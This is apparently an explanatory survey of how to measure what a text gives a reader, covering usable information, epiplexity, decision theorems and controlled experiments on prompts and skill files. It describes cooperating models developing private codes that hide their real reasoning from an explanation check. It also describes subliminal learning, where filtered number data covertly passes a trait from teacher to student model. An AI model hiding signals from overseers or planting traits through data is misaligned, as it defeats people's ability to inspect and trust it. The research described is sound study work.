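A group can succeed without agreeing on a common code. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten networks to pick out one of three colours with a single symbol. When half the networks only spoke and half only listened, they succeeded 97.4% of the time. Yet two speakers who saw the same colours chose the same symbol only 5.8% of the time, because the listeners had learned each speaker's separate code. When every network both spoke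 and listened, and listeners also learned to imitate speakers, they succeeded 99.1% of the time and speakers agreed 93.2% of the time. Without imitation, speakers still agreed 76.5% of the time.

Toquebiau and colleagues also added a newcomer to groups of 100 that had already reached 95% success. The newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to reach the same level when the group had trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 when imitation was strongest and the language most uniform. An ideal interpreter needs no practice with either language, so the information term does not include this learning time.

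Private codes can also arise in ordinary English. In *selective rationalisation*, one model picks a few words from a text and a second model classifies the text from those words alone. The chosen words are supposed to explain the classification. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes how the two models can develop a private code instead. The first model could pick only the opening word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The second model would then classify every review correctly from the position of the word, and the word itself would not explain the classification.

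Something similar happened in practice with a beer review that called the drink "really cloudy" and said that it "looks pretty gross". A selector given the predicted label picked out a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no". *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* counters such codes with a third model, which classifies the review from the leftover words. The selector is trained to make this model fail, so it can't leave behind the words that reveal the label. With this addition, the selector chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

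*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) uses a rival selector that picks words to support the wrong label. If a comma stands for "negative", the rival can select a comma too, so the code no longer gives an advantage to the selector supporting the correct label. Rewarding information alone doesn't prevent such codes. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) points out that two sufficiently powerful models can maximise the mutual information between the chosen words and the label by developing a code of their own.

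The third-model remedy relies on the words the selector leaves out. When a model writes a hint from scratch, there are no left-out words to check, so a private code is harder to rule out.

### Reasoning without new data counts as none

The information term also gives some useful texts no credit at all. Suppose the writer sees the same question as the reader and nothing else that bears on the answer. The text can then depend only on the question and on chance, so for an ideal interpreter it leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged:

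*p*(*Y* | *X*, *T*) = *p*(*Y* | *X*), so I(*Y*; *T* | *X*) = 0

If the writer had only the question to work from, the text scores zero, however good its reasoning is. This applies equally to a proof, a worked calculation and a page of nonsense.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) accepted a similar result in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. They imagined an ideal receiver who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics. For this receiver, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, and neither does a theorem of geometry if the receiver already has the axioms. They also recognized a psychological sense of "information", in which the same sentences could be highly informative to some people. They compared their ideal receiver to the ideal gas of physics, which is useful in theory although no real gas behaves exactly like it.

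In the three-term identity, the help a real reader gets from the multiplication appears as corrected error. A reader who gives 323 a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. If a worked solution makes the reader certain of 323, the reader gains 3 bits, all from the fall in error.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe the problem as a paradox. In classical information theory, a fixed procedure cannot add information to its input. Yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and models improve when they train on data from other models. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at games from their rules and a learning algorithm, both short to describe. Finzi and colleagues argue that the paradox arises because the classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

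Their discussion of pseudorandom generators suggests an extreme case. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of bits that look random. Suppose a question shows enough of the string to determine the seed and asks for the next bit. An ideal interpreter works out the seed at once, so a text stating the seed carries zero bits for it. If the generator is secure, a practical reader without the text can do little better than guess, so being able to calculate the next bit from the text is a gain of almost one bit. A writer with enough computing time could have found the seed from the question alone by trying every possibility.

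We cannot use the corrected-error terms to measure useful content instead, because they also include gains from exploitation. For example, if the "@" separator that raised GPT-4o's exam score also improved its log loss, that improvement would appear as corrected error. A proof and a punctuation mark that happens to help can therefore have the same values for all three terms.

The problems of the private code and the uncredited proof have the same cause. An ideal interpreter already knows every code and has already drawn every conclusion, so it overvalues texts that only a trained partner can read and undervalues texts that save the reader work. Usable information addresses both problems by replacing the ideal interpreter with the best member of a specified family of limited readers.

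## Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal interpreter with a *predictive family*, the set of prediction methods available to a limited reader. A family might contain every linear formula or every setting of one neural network's weights. *Usable information*, also called V-information after the symbol V for the family, is how much a text lowers the best average log loss the family can reach.

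For a question *X*, an answer *Y* and a text *T*, let *f*(*Y* | *X*) be the probability that a member *f* of the family gives to the right answer without the text, and *f*(*Y* | *X*, *T*) the probability with it. Then:

H_V(*Y* | *X*) = lowest value, over all *f* in V, of E[−log₂ *f*(*Y* | *X*)]

H_V(*Y* | *X*, *T*) = lowest value, over all *f* in V, of E[−log₂ *f*(*Y* | *X*, *T*)]

usable information = H_V(*Y* | *X*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

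Xu and colleagues defined the measure for a reader with no separate question. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses the version above, for a reader who already has other data. The member of the family that does best without the text may differ from the one that does best with it. If the family contains every possible method, the two lowest losses are ordinary entropies and usable information equals mutual information.

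Xu and colleagues also require *optional ignorance*, which means that for any prediction a member of the family can make, the family must include a member that makes that prediction regardless of the text. A reader with a question must therefore be able to ignore the text and still use the question. Usable information then cannot be negative, because a reader who has the text can still use the method that works best without it.

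Their main example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. An interpreter with unlimited computing power can decrypt them, so they have high mutual information with the opponent's plans. A family of ordinary language models without the key can extract almost nothing. When someone decrypts the messages, the mutual information stays the same, but the usable information rises from nearly zero to whatever the models can get from plain text.

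Processing a text can increase the information that a limited reader can use, even though a fixed procedure cannot add information to its input under the *data processing inequality*. The proof of that inequality assumes a reader who could have done the same computation unaided. A limited reader can't do every computation, so it can benefit when someone else does one and supplies the result. Processing can also reduce usable information, as encryption does.

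Usable information therefore includes the benefit of a worked solution, such as the one for 17 × 19. If the working lowers a family's best average loss by 3 bits, it has 3 bits of usable information for that family.

### The value of a single text

Usable information is an average over many questions and texts. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a version for single cases. Let *g* be the member with the lowest average loss without the text, and *g*′ the member with the lowest average loss with it. For a question *x*, a text *t* and a right answer *y*:

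pointwise usable information = log₂ *g*′(*y* | *x*, *t*) − log₂ *g*(*y* | *x*)

The average of this quantity over all cases is the usable information. A single value can be negative because *g*′ is the best member on average, not in every case. Suppose a hint gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. With the hint, the best member gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.9. When the hint is right, the pointwise value is 0.85 bits. When it is wrong, the right answer gets a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the value is −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, so following the hint is still the best policy.

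To estimate the measure, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same language model twice, once on inputs with their labels and once on the labels with a blank input, and compared the two on examples held back from training. One of their datasets, CoLA, consists of sentences that experts have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. "Cynthia chewed" was labeled "ungrammatical" and scored −3.51 bits, so the model given the sentence assigned this label about one eleventh of the probability that the other model did. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences had the wrong label. A negative value can therefore come from a wrong label as well as from a misleading text or a weak reader.

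The same method can show which parts of a text hold usable information. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) examined SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The whole pairs held 0.969 bits of usable information for the model T5. The words shared by the two sentences held 0.289 bits alone, although word overlap is a poor guide to whether one statement follows from another. In a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, a list of offensive words held 0.563 of the 0.649 bits available to another model, so a high total can come largely from a shallow cue.

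### Choosing the family

The narrowest family is a single frozen reader. The lowest losses with and without the text are then that reader's own losses, so the "usable information" is its gain. This gain can be negative even on average, because a frozen reader may be unable to ignore a distracting text. Such a family fails the requirement of optional ignorance, but it matches how people use most language models, with fixed weights and a prompt.

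In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) estimated pointwise values for frozen models by showing each model a few worked examples in the prompt instead of retraining it. They concluded that the estimates are stable, partly because the average value did not differ significantly between sets of worked examples. However, the values of individual cases were less consistent. When the examples changed, the median correlation between the old and new values was 0.71, but 23% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.3. The estimates agreed more between models with similar designs and training data.

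A trainable family contains every reader that training could produce from a given starting model. It satisfies optional ignorance. Under this family, a text gets credit for content that current readers overlook, but a private code also gets full credit. The result also depends on the starting model. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that pointwise values from different trained models had correlations above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA.

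The third option is a named panel of frozen readers, together with the option for each to answer without the text. A panel can't learn a new code during the measurement, and anyone can check who is on it. But its usable information may differ from the gain of every reader in it. Suppose a panel has two readers with these average losses in bits:

| | Loss without the text | Loss with the text | Gain |
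|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Expert | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Best of the panel | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The expert does better without the text and the novice does better with it, perhaps because the text suits the novice's way of working. The panel's usable information is 0.5 bits, while the average gain is 0.85. A researcher who wants to know how much the text helps typical readers needs the average gain. Usable information instead measures how much the text improves on the best that anyone in the panel could already do.

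A larger family never has a higher loss. If every member of a family V also belongs to a family W, then W's search for the lowest loss covers all of V's candidates and possibly some better ones. Therefore:

H_W(*Y* | *X*) ≤ H_V(*Y* | *X*) and H_W(*Y* | *X*, *T*) ≤ H_V(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

Usable information is the difference between these losses, so it can move in either direction:

change in usable information = fall in the loss without the text − fall in the loss with the text, with the sign reversed

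In the example, the text has 1.5 bits of usable information for a family containing only the novice. Adding the expert lowers the loss without the text by 1 bit and leaves the loss with the text unchanged, so usable information falls to 0.5 bits. If a text is encrypted, adding a reader who has the key increases usable information, because it lowers only the loss with the text.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that a dataset is at least as easy for a larger family of models as for a smaller one. This holds in their setting, where the reader starts with no question and both families can learn how common each label is. The two families then have the same loss without the input, and moving to the larger family can lower only the loss with the input. But a reader of a hint starts with a question, and a more capable reader can often answer it without the hint.

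Whether gains from exploitation count as usable information also depends on the choice of family. If a punctuation mark helps only because every reader in the family mishandles the alternatives, the whole gain counts as usable information. Adding a repaired reader that handles any punctuation lowers the loss on text without the mark and can reduce the usable information to zero. The measure therefore separates information from exploitation only if the family includes a reader without the relevant defect.

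### The same facts in a form that one reader cannot use

*MaSRead* (Baquero, Brito and Resende, 2026) compared two readers of the same facts. Its system lets AI agents share stored internal states instead of text. When a question arrives, the system selects the relevant states, has a model restate the contents of each in words, and gives the restatements to the model to answer from.

In one type of task, called a hub, a player collects coloured objects and has to work out a score. One piece of text gives the points for each colour, another gives the rule that large objects count double, and a third lists what the player collected. If red is worth 2 points, blue 3 and green 4, a player with two large red objects, three small green ones and one large blue one scores 8 + 12 + 6 = 26.

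On 100 such tasks, a fixed rule that looked up each value in the restatements and added the results was right 99% of the time. The model Qwen3-1.7B, with its weights frozen, was right only 40% of the time from the same restatements, but 94% of the time when it read the full original text in a single prompt. Allowing longer restatements lowered its score from 40% to 36%.

Baquero and colleagues conclude that the restatements contain the information needed to answer and that the reader is the limit. The fixed rule's score supports the first claim, but the second is only part of the explanation, because the same reader did well with the original text. The restatements kept almost all of the information but in a form that this model used badly, and Baquero and colleagues acknowledge that the restatements' terseness was part of the problem. The restatements are nearly as good as a text can be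 for a family of readers that includes the fixed rule, but far worse than the original for a family that contains only the frozen model. The experiment measured accuracy, not log loss, so it does not give the difference in bits.

The gap between the system's score and the full-text score was smaller with a larger model. When the system ran from start to finish, Qwen3-1.7B scored 44%, against 92% with the full text, and Qwen3-8B scored 62%, against 88%.

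### Measuring text written for machines

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) relies on usable information to study whether online sellers' texts have changed since AI agents began to read them. It defines a *mecha-nudge* as a change in how someone presents choices that systematically influences AI agents without making the choices materially harder for people. A mecha-nudge need not be deliberate, since a seller might copy a successful competitor.

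Frey and Ethayarajh analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. About one million dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. GPT-5-mini acted as a shopping agent, selecting or passing over each listing. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict these decisions, once from the text of the listings and once from a blank input, with separate models for the periods before and after the release. They balanced the sample so that the two decisions were equally common, which set the maximum usable information at 1 bit.

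Listings from before the release held 0.645 bits of usable information about the agent's decision, so the measure could rise by at most 0.355 bits. Later listings held 0.143 bits more, or 40% of the possible increase. After adjusting for price, reviews, ratings and discounts, the increase was 0.117 bits. The measure jumped soon after the release, declined, and rose again from late 2024, when ChatGPT gained a search function that could read live listings.

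Two comparisons make some other explanations less likely. When GPT-5-mini rewrote old listings while keeping their facts, usable information rose by only 0.019 bits, so AI rephrasing alone does not reproduce the change. Descriptions of medicines, which follow standard templates, showed no detectable increase over the same period. But the data are observational, and Frey and Ethayarajh do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it.

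They also asked people to judge the listings and estimate how well another person who could see the listing would guess their choice. By this measure, the usable information for people changed by −0.015 bits in the later listings (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014). The change therefore appears to favour machines, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the one for machines comes from a trained predictor and the one for people comes from their own estimates.

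In this study, *Y* is the agent's decision, not a fact about the product. A higher value means the text makes the decision easier to predict, whether the agent selects the listing or rejects it. The words "scarce" and "junk", for example, both made decisions more predictable. A clear statement of a product's quality could raise the measure, but so could a phrase that exploits a flaw in GPT-5-mini. To measure how well a listing informs a buyer, a researcher would have to replace the agent's decision with something the buyer wants to know, such as whether the product will last.

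### What a reader can learn beyond one question

Usable information is always about a particular answer, but a reader can also learn things from a text that help with questions nobody has asked yet. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring this with *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

The definition starts with the problem of describing a dataset as briefly as possible. A description consists of a model of the data and the extra bits needed to reconstruct the data using the model. The best model is the one that gives the shortest total description among those that run within a fixed computing budget. Epiplexity is the information in that model. The extra bits are the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that an observer with that budget cannot predict.

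A file of random passwords has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because it has no pattern to learn. A page that repeats one line has little of either. Working code can have high epiplexity, because predicting it requires a model of how its parts depend on one another.

Finzi and colleagues suggest a rough estimate, which is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Suppose a model's loss on four successive items is 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and 2 bits is as low as it gets. The first two losses are 3 bits and 1 bit above that level, so the estimate is 4 bits. If the loss stays at 8 bits, the estimate is zero, because the model has learned nothing, even though the data is less predictable.

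Unlike entropy and mutual information, epiplexity can depend on the order of the data. For instance, language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse. Epiplexity can also exceed the complexity of the process that produced the data. Conway's Game of Life follows a few simple rules on a grid, but they produce shapes that move and interact. An observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but a limited one does better by learning what the shapes do, so it has more to learn.

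With epiplexity, a writer of instruction files can also ask how much lasting skill a collection of texts could teach a model in training. But epiplexity does not measure whether the learned structure is relevant, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee better results on any specific new task. A detailed history of an imaginary country could have high epiplexity and still not help a model with spreadsheets. Epiplexity also doesn't measure how much a hint helps a frozen reader, whose weights do not change.

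### When one text is better for every ideal reader

One text can also be at least as good as another for every ideal reader, whatever the task. Under David Blackwell's theorem, a result from statistics, this is true exactly when the second text is a degraded version of the first. That means someone who saw only the first text could produce the second by leaving out detail or adding random errors, without knowing anything else about the truth.

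Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that degrading a signal cannot make it better for any decision. He proved the converse only for cases with two possible states of the world. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a general proof of the converse and credited Sherman and Stein with an earlier one for signals with finitely many outcomes.

Suppose again that the correct column of a workbook is equally likely to be A, B, C or D. One hint names the column, and another gives only the pair that contains it, either "A or B" or "C or D". Anyone who has the exact hint can work out the vaguer one, so an ideal reader never does better with the vaguer hint.

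Two texts usually cannot be ranked this way. The hint that gives a pair carries 1 bit of mutual information, while a hint that states only whether the column is A carries 0.81 bits. But a reader who needs to know only whether the column is A is always right with the second hint, and right at most 75% of the time with the first. Neither hint is a degraded version of the other, so which one is better depends on the task and cannot be determined from the number of bits alone.

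For transfer between readers, the theorem predicts that ideal readers will agree on the order of two texts if one is a degraded version of the other, but not that they will gain equally. For example, a reader who needs only the pair gains nothing more from the exact column, while a reader who has to edit that column gains a lot. If neither text is a degraded version of the other, two ideal readers with different tasks can prefer different texts, even though neither reader has a defect.

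A related theorem compares having a text with having none. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker never expects to do worse by collecting free evidence before choosing. Frank Ramsey had reached the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner of the argument in 1931. Without the evidence, the decision-maker has to pick one action for all cases, whereas with it they can pick the best action for each possible finding. They can still pick the original action, so the expected result is at least as good, and it is better if some finding could make them change to a better action.

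The theorem concerns expected results, so a true but unrepresentative fact can still lead to a worse decision in a particular case. It also assumes that looking at the evidence does not itself change what the actions are worth. For example, reading the last page of a detective novel first can spoil the book, even though it takes no effort. Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem's conclusion is false without such assumptions.

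Both theorems also assume that the reader updates its beliefs correctly. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows what can happen when it doesn't. In his example, a risky action gains 20 if a certain state holds and loses 30 if it doesn't, while doing nothing yields zero. The state has a probability of 1/2, but the risky action is worth taking only if that probability is above 3/5.

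Suppose a favourable signal should raise the probability of the state to 9/16, and the only other possible signal rules the state out. An ideal reader does nothing in either case. A reader who overreacts and believes 5/8 after the favourable signal takes the risk and loses 1.88 on average each time, so this reader would have been better off with no signal.

A reader who underreacts can lose from extra detail. Suppose a reader always moves only halfway from 1/2 to the correct probability. Whitmeyer compares a detailed signal, which leads to a correct probability of 0, 5/8 or 7/8, each a third of the time, with a degraded version of it, which leads to 0 or 3/4. An ideal reader earns 5 on average from either. The underreacting reader also earns 5 from the degraded signal, because when the correct probability is 3/4, their belief is 5/8, which is high enough to act on. With the detailed signal,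 when the correct probability is 5/8, their belief is only 9/16, so they miss a profitable chance and earn 4.58 on average.

Whitmeyer considers rules that turn the correct probabilities into a reader's beliefs in a fixed way, whatever the signal, and proves that correct updating is the only such rule under which more information never hurts and always helps in at least one decision. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) shows that signals can still be ranked consistently under some other rules if the comparison covers only certain decisions. The condition is that the rule is "divisible", meaning that the reader reaches the same belief whether evidence arrives all at once or in parts.

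A language model that changes its answer when only a separator changes does not update correctly, so neither theorem guarantees that a more informative text will help it. A detailed file can make a model's answers worse even if a shorter version of the same file would improve them. That result would show a limit in how the model reads, but not that the detailed file contains less information.

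## Counterfactual tests that change the text or the reader

Measuring a text's value in bits requires either the true distribution or a chosen family of readers. An experimenter with one text and one reader can instead change a single property of either, keep the rest the same and measure the gain again. This is a *counterfactual test*, because it estimates what the gain would have been if that property had been different. Four changes are especially informative:

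| Change | What stays the same | What a smaller gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reword or reformat the text | Its meaning | The reader depends on particular wording or layout |
| Make the advice wrong | Its form and subject | The reader uses the content |
| Substitute unrelated text | Its length and style | Relevance matters, not just extra text |
| Repair a suspected weakness of the reader | The text | The text was exploiting the weakness or compensating for it |

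It is hard to reword a text without also changing its content. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) rewrites 88 skill documents from SkillsBench in four ways, from abstract principles to a step-by-step checklist. Each rewrite starts from a list of the essential content, and an audit checks that the new version keeps that content and adds nothing unsupported. The researchers note that the versions may still differ in length, order, terminology and emphasis, and slightly in meaning.

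The opposite test keeps a text's form but corrupts its meaning. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to write pairs of skills with the same intended scope, one useful and one "toxic". Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps. It succeeded 23% of the time with no skills, 40% with the useful ones and 20% with the toxic ones, so having the form of a skill was not enough to produce the gain. The benefit of the useful skills is the 17-point gain over no skills, because the 20-point gap between useful and toxic skills also includes any harm from bad advice. That harm is uncertain, since the drop from 23% to 20% is about one task in 30.

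If a gain remains after a text's content is corrupted, that gain must come from something other than the content's truth. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) cites a finding by Min and colleagues that the correctness of the labels in a prompt's worked examples mattered less than the format of the examples and the kind of inputs they showed.

Huang's own experiment used unrelated text as a control. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each of four kinds of data-science work, and the control was guidance on office supplies with the same layout and almost exactly the same length. Nine model configurations attempted 56 tasks. The pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the data-science skills and 66.9% with the office-supply guidance, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment did not include an expert-written skill, so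 it is unclear whether these tasks would have revealed a real benefit.

*SkillCenter* (2026) compares the effect of relevant skills with that of irrelevant ones. On ordinary programming and data tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% with no skills, 83% with three skills found by keyword search and 84% with three irrelevant skills of matched length. The similar scores suggest that the extra text, rather than bad advice, caused most of the loss. A second set of tasks depended on arbitrary rules, such as an invented checksum, that appeared only in an accompanying skill. All four models tested scored zero on these tasks, with or without irrelevant skills, but between 72% and 100% with the right skill. Because the tasks were designed so that nobody could guess the rules, the result shows that these models can use a missing fact, but not how often a skill supplies one.

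Haiku's scores also show that a file's measured benefit depends on the baseline. A file that left Haiku's pass rate at 87% would be no better than an empty prompt, so a user would have no reason to add it. The same file would score 3 points higher than irrelevant text of equal length, and a researcher could count those points as the benefit of its content.

A common repair test has the harness enforce a valid output format, or makes the reader choose from a fixed list of answers, so that messy output no longer loses points. Huang designed a repair for a different suspected weakness, which is that a model may follow a skill's general advice when it conflicts with the instructions for a particular task. An extra condition adds a sentence telling the model that the task takes priority, which should prevent some failures if confusion about priority causes them. However, the added sentence is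 also text and could affect the reader in other ways, so a change to the harness is easier to interpret.

### A two-by-two design

Changing one property at a time can miss what two properties do together. A two-by-two design tests content and format separately and in combination. Suppose a reader attempts 100 tasks under each of four conditions, with these invented scores:

| | Plain format | Helpful format |
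|---|---|---|
| **No useful content** | 40 | 46 |
| **Useful content** | 52 | 60 |

The effects relative to the score of 40 are:

content alone = 52 − 40 = 12

format alone = 46 − 40 = 6

interaction = 60 − 52 − 46 + 40 = 2

The complete text gains 20 points. Content alone and format alone explain 18 of them, and the interaction is the remaining 2.

Adding content alone to an empty prompt raises the score by 12 points, and adding format alone raises it by 6, for a sum of 18. Adding both raises it by 20, so 2 points appear only when both are present. Removing content from the complete text lowers the score by 14, and removing format instead lowers it by 8. These losses add up to 22, more than the whole gain, because they count the same 2 points twice. A researcher can split the 2 points equally and credit content with 13 points and format with 7, which add up to the total gain. The equal split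 is a convention, not a finding about the text.

The interaction also depends on the scale. In the example, content multiplies the score by 1.3 and format multiplies it by 1.15. Together they should multiply it by 1.495, and the complete text multiplies it by 1.5, so there is almost no interaction on a multiplicative scale. The interaction is also hard to measure. If each condition used a separate set of 100 tasks, its standard error would be about ten points. Using the same tasks in every condition reduces the error, but perhaps not enough to detect an effect of two points.

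Huang used a full two-by-two design. Each version of a skill kept the core instructions and added worked examples, reference notes, both or neither. All four versions and the condition with no skill scored between 67.3% and 68.5%, so the interaction between examples and notes can be at most 2.4 percentage points in either direction.

Repairing a defect can increase a measured gain as well as remove one. In the invented example, suppose the helpful format works only by preventing invalid output, and the experimenter changes the harness so that output is always valid. The reader might then score 46 without the content and 60 with it, in either format. The gain of the complete text falls from 20 points to 14, so 6 points were due to the defect. But the gain from content in the plain format rises from 12 to 14, because invalid output had been lowering the measured benefit. Content now adds the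 same amount in both formats, so the interaction disappears.

### Controls in The Quine Test

*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) tests whether a language model can describe itself well enough for another model to make the same choices. The title refers to a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. Ten models wrote descriptions of themselves, which served as prompts for other models and for fresh copies of the writer. These readers answered 110 two-option questions, such as whether a headline should give a rounded figure or the exact one.

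This experiment measures *fidelity*, or how closely a reader's choices match the writer's. Fidelity is one minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to 1 bit, so identical patterns of choice score 1.

A fresh copy of a model that read its own description scored 0.918 on average, so the description seems to have moved the model by 0.082 from a perfect 1. Two controls reduce that figure. The first repeated the original measurement without a description and gave 0.979. That 0.021 shortfall arises because a model's sampled answers vary from run to run, and it accounts for about a quarter of the apparent shift.

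The second control replaced the description with unrelated prose of about the same length. Average fidelity was 0.954 after a passage on ocean currents and 0.943 after one on everyday scenes. The description lowered fidelity by a further 0.036 compared with the ocean passage and 0.025 compared with the everyday scenes, but only the first difference was statistically significant. The models also differed widely. Grok 4.3 fell to 0.843 after reading its own description, but only to 0.968 after the ocean passage.

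The same controls apply when the reader is a different model. A description changed the reader's probability of choosing an option by 0.119 per question on average. Unrelated prose changed it by 0.094, and two runs of the same reader under the same prompt differed by 0.044. Without these controls, 0.119 would look like strong evidence that readers use the descriptions. Most of the change also didn't bring the reader's choices closer to the writer's. Fidelity to the writer fell from 0.892 before reading to 0.875 after the description and 0.883 after unrelated prose.

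The readers can use a prompt to copy another model's choices, so an inability to do so does not explain these results. When Babu and colleagues listed a writer's actual answers to the 110 questions, fidelity rose from 0.863 to 0.960 in one group of three models. In another test, they gave models an explicit set of preferences and asked them to describe themselves. Those descriptions raised other models' fidelity by 0.185, almost as much as the original instructions did (0.198). The readers can therefore follow a description of preferences, but the models' ordinary descriptions of themselves did not convey their preferences. Paraphrasing the ordinary descriptions made little difference, although little can change in a paraphrase test when the original text produces no gain.

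The order of options distorted another condition, in which the researchers conveyed a model's preferences by listing 30 of its choices, always with the chosen option first. Readers then picked the first option 62.7% of the time, up from 49.5%, and their fidelity to the writer fell by 0.061. Randomising the order brought the rate back to 51.4%, but fidelity still fell by 0.043. When the researchers also used a larger set of questions that models answered more consistently, it fell by only 0.008. Each correction changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the original loss came from the order.

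### Subliminal learning as a test on both sides

Unrelated text is a fair control only if it carries nothing that affects the outcome. Research on *subliminal learning* shows that text can look unrelated to a trait and still pass it on to some readers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter keeps only the responses that consist entirely of such numbers and separators. A student model trains on these responses without seeing the teacher's instruction. The student may then favour cats when asked for its favourite animal.

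Here the text changes the reader's weights instead of appearing in its prompt, and the outcome is a preference rather than task success. The tests still follow the same logic, because the filter changes the text by removing its evident meaning, and training a different student changes the reader.

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined which shared properties matter, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. Control students trained on numbers from a model with no added preference. The table shows how many of the other students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median rise among those students in the probability of naming it:

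| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a common base model, but it is much stronger with one. The gap was smaller within the OLMo family, where the median was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 for different ones. In other experiments, when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, using the same base model gave no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so they give the student more information than filtered numbers do.

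The researchers also altered the text by replacing each number with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher began a response with each number. This destroyed the order of the numbers and their connection to the prompt. The new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier studies of larger chat models, shuffling the numbers across responses had removed most of the effect. So in Pythia, much of the signal is in the number frequencies, which a person could count without coming to prefer cats.

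*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why the signal works better for some readers than others. A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that, when added, makes the model more likely to show a trait. Adding the vector also helps a model predict text from a teacher with that trait. This help was most reliable when the vector and the text came from the same model, and weaker across models.

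Changing the prompt can remove the effect even within one student model. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. When they asked the trained model about animals, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves under the same prompt, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The same weights under two different prompts therefore count as two readers.

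Nief and colleagues also found that the effect vanished when training updated all the weights. They concluded that it is a by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo later produced the effect in a Pythia model by training all the weights, so it does not always require LoRA.

Ordinary prose seems to carry traits between different models more easily than numbers do. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a study in which prose passed a trait between different architectures. Its researchers suggested that using numbers was one reason Cloud and colleagues' attempts mostly failed. But prose also leaves more room for related meanings. A filter that deletes every mention of cats could still leave in an enthusiasm for napping in the sun, so an effect that survives the filter need not come from a private code.

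### Why a paraphrase is never quite neutral

All these tests aim to change one property and leave the rest alone, but experimenters cannot be sure of doing so with text. Adding "useful content" to a prompt means adding particular sentences, which also have a length, a tone and a position.

Political scientists face this problem when they study how people respond to speeches and advertisements. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) use the term *codebook function* for the rule a researcher uses to reduce a text to a few features, in their example whether a candidate's biography mentions military service. To treat a difference in responses as the effect of that feature, the researcher must assume that any two texts with the same features produce the same average response, which the paper calls *sufficiency*. If two biographies mention military service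 but only one adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged, voters would probably respond to them differently, even though the codebook function codes them the same way.

Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call the feature of interest a *latent treatment* because a researcher can change it only by changing the text. They prove that assigning texts to readers at random is not enough to identify the feature's effect. Randomisation makes the groups of readers comparable, but the features within the texts are still correlated with each other.

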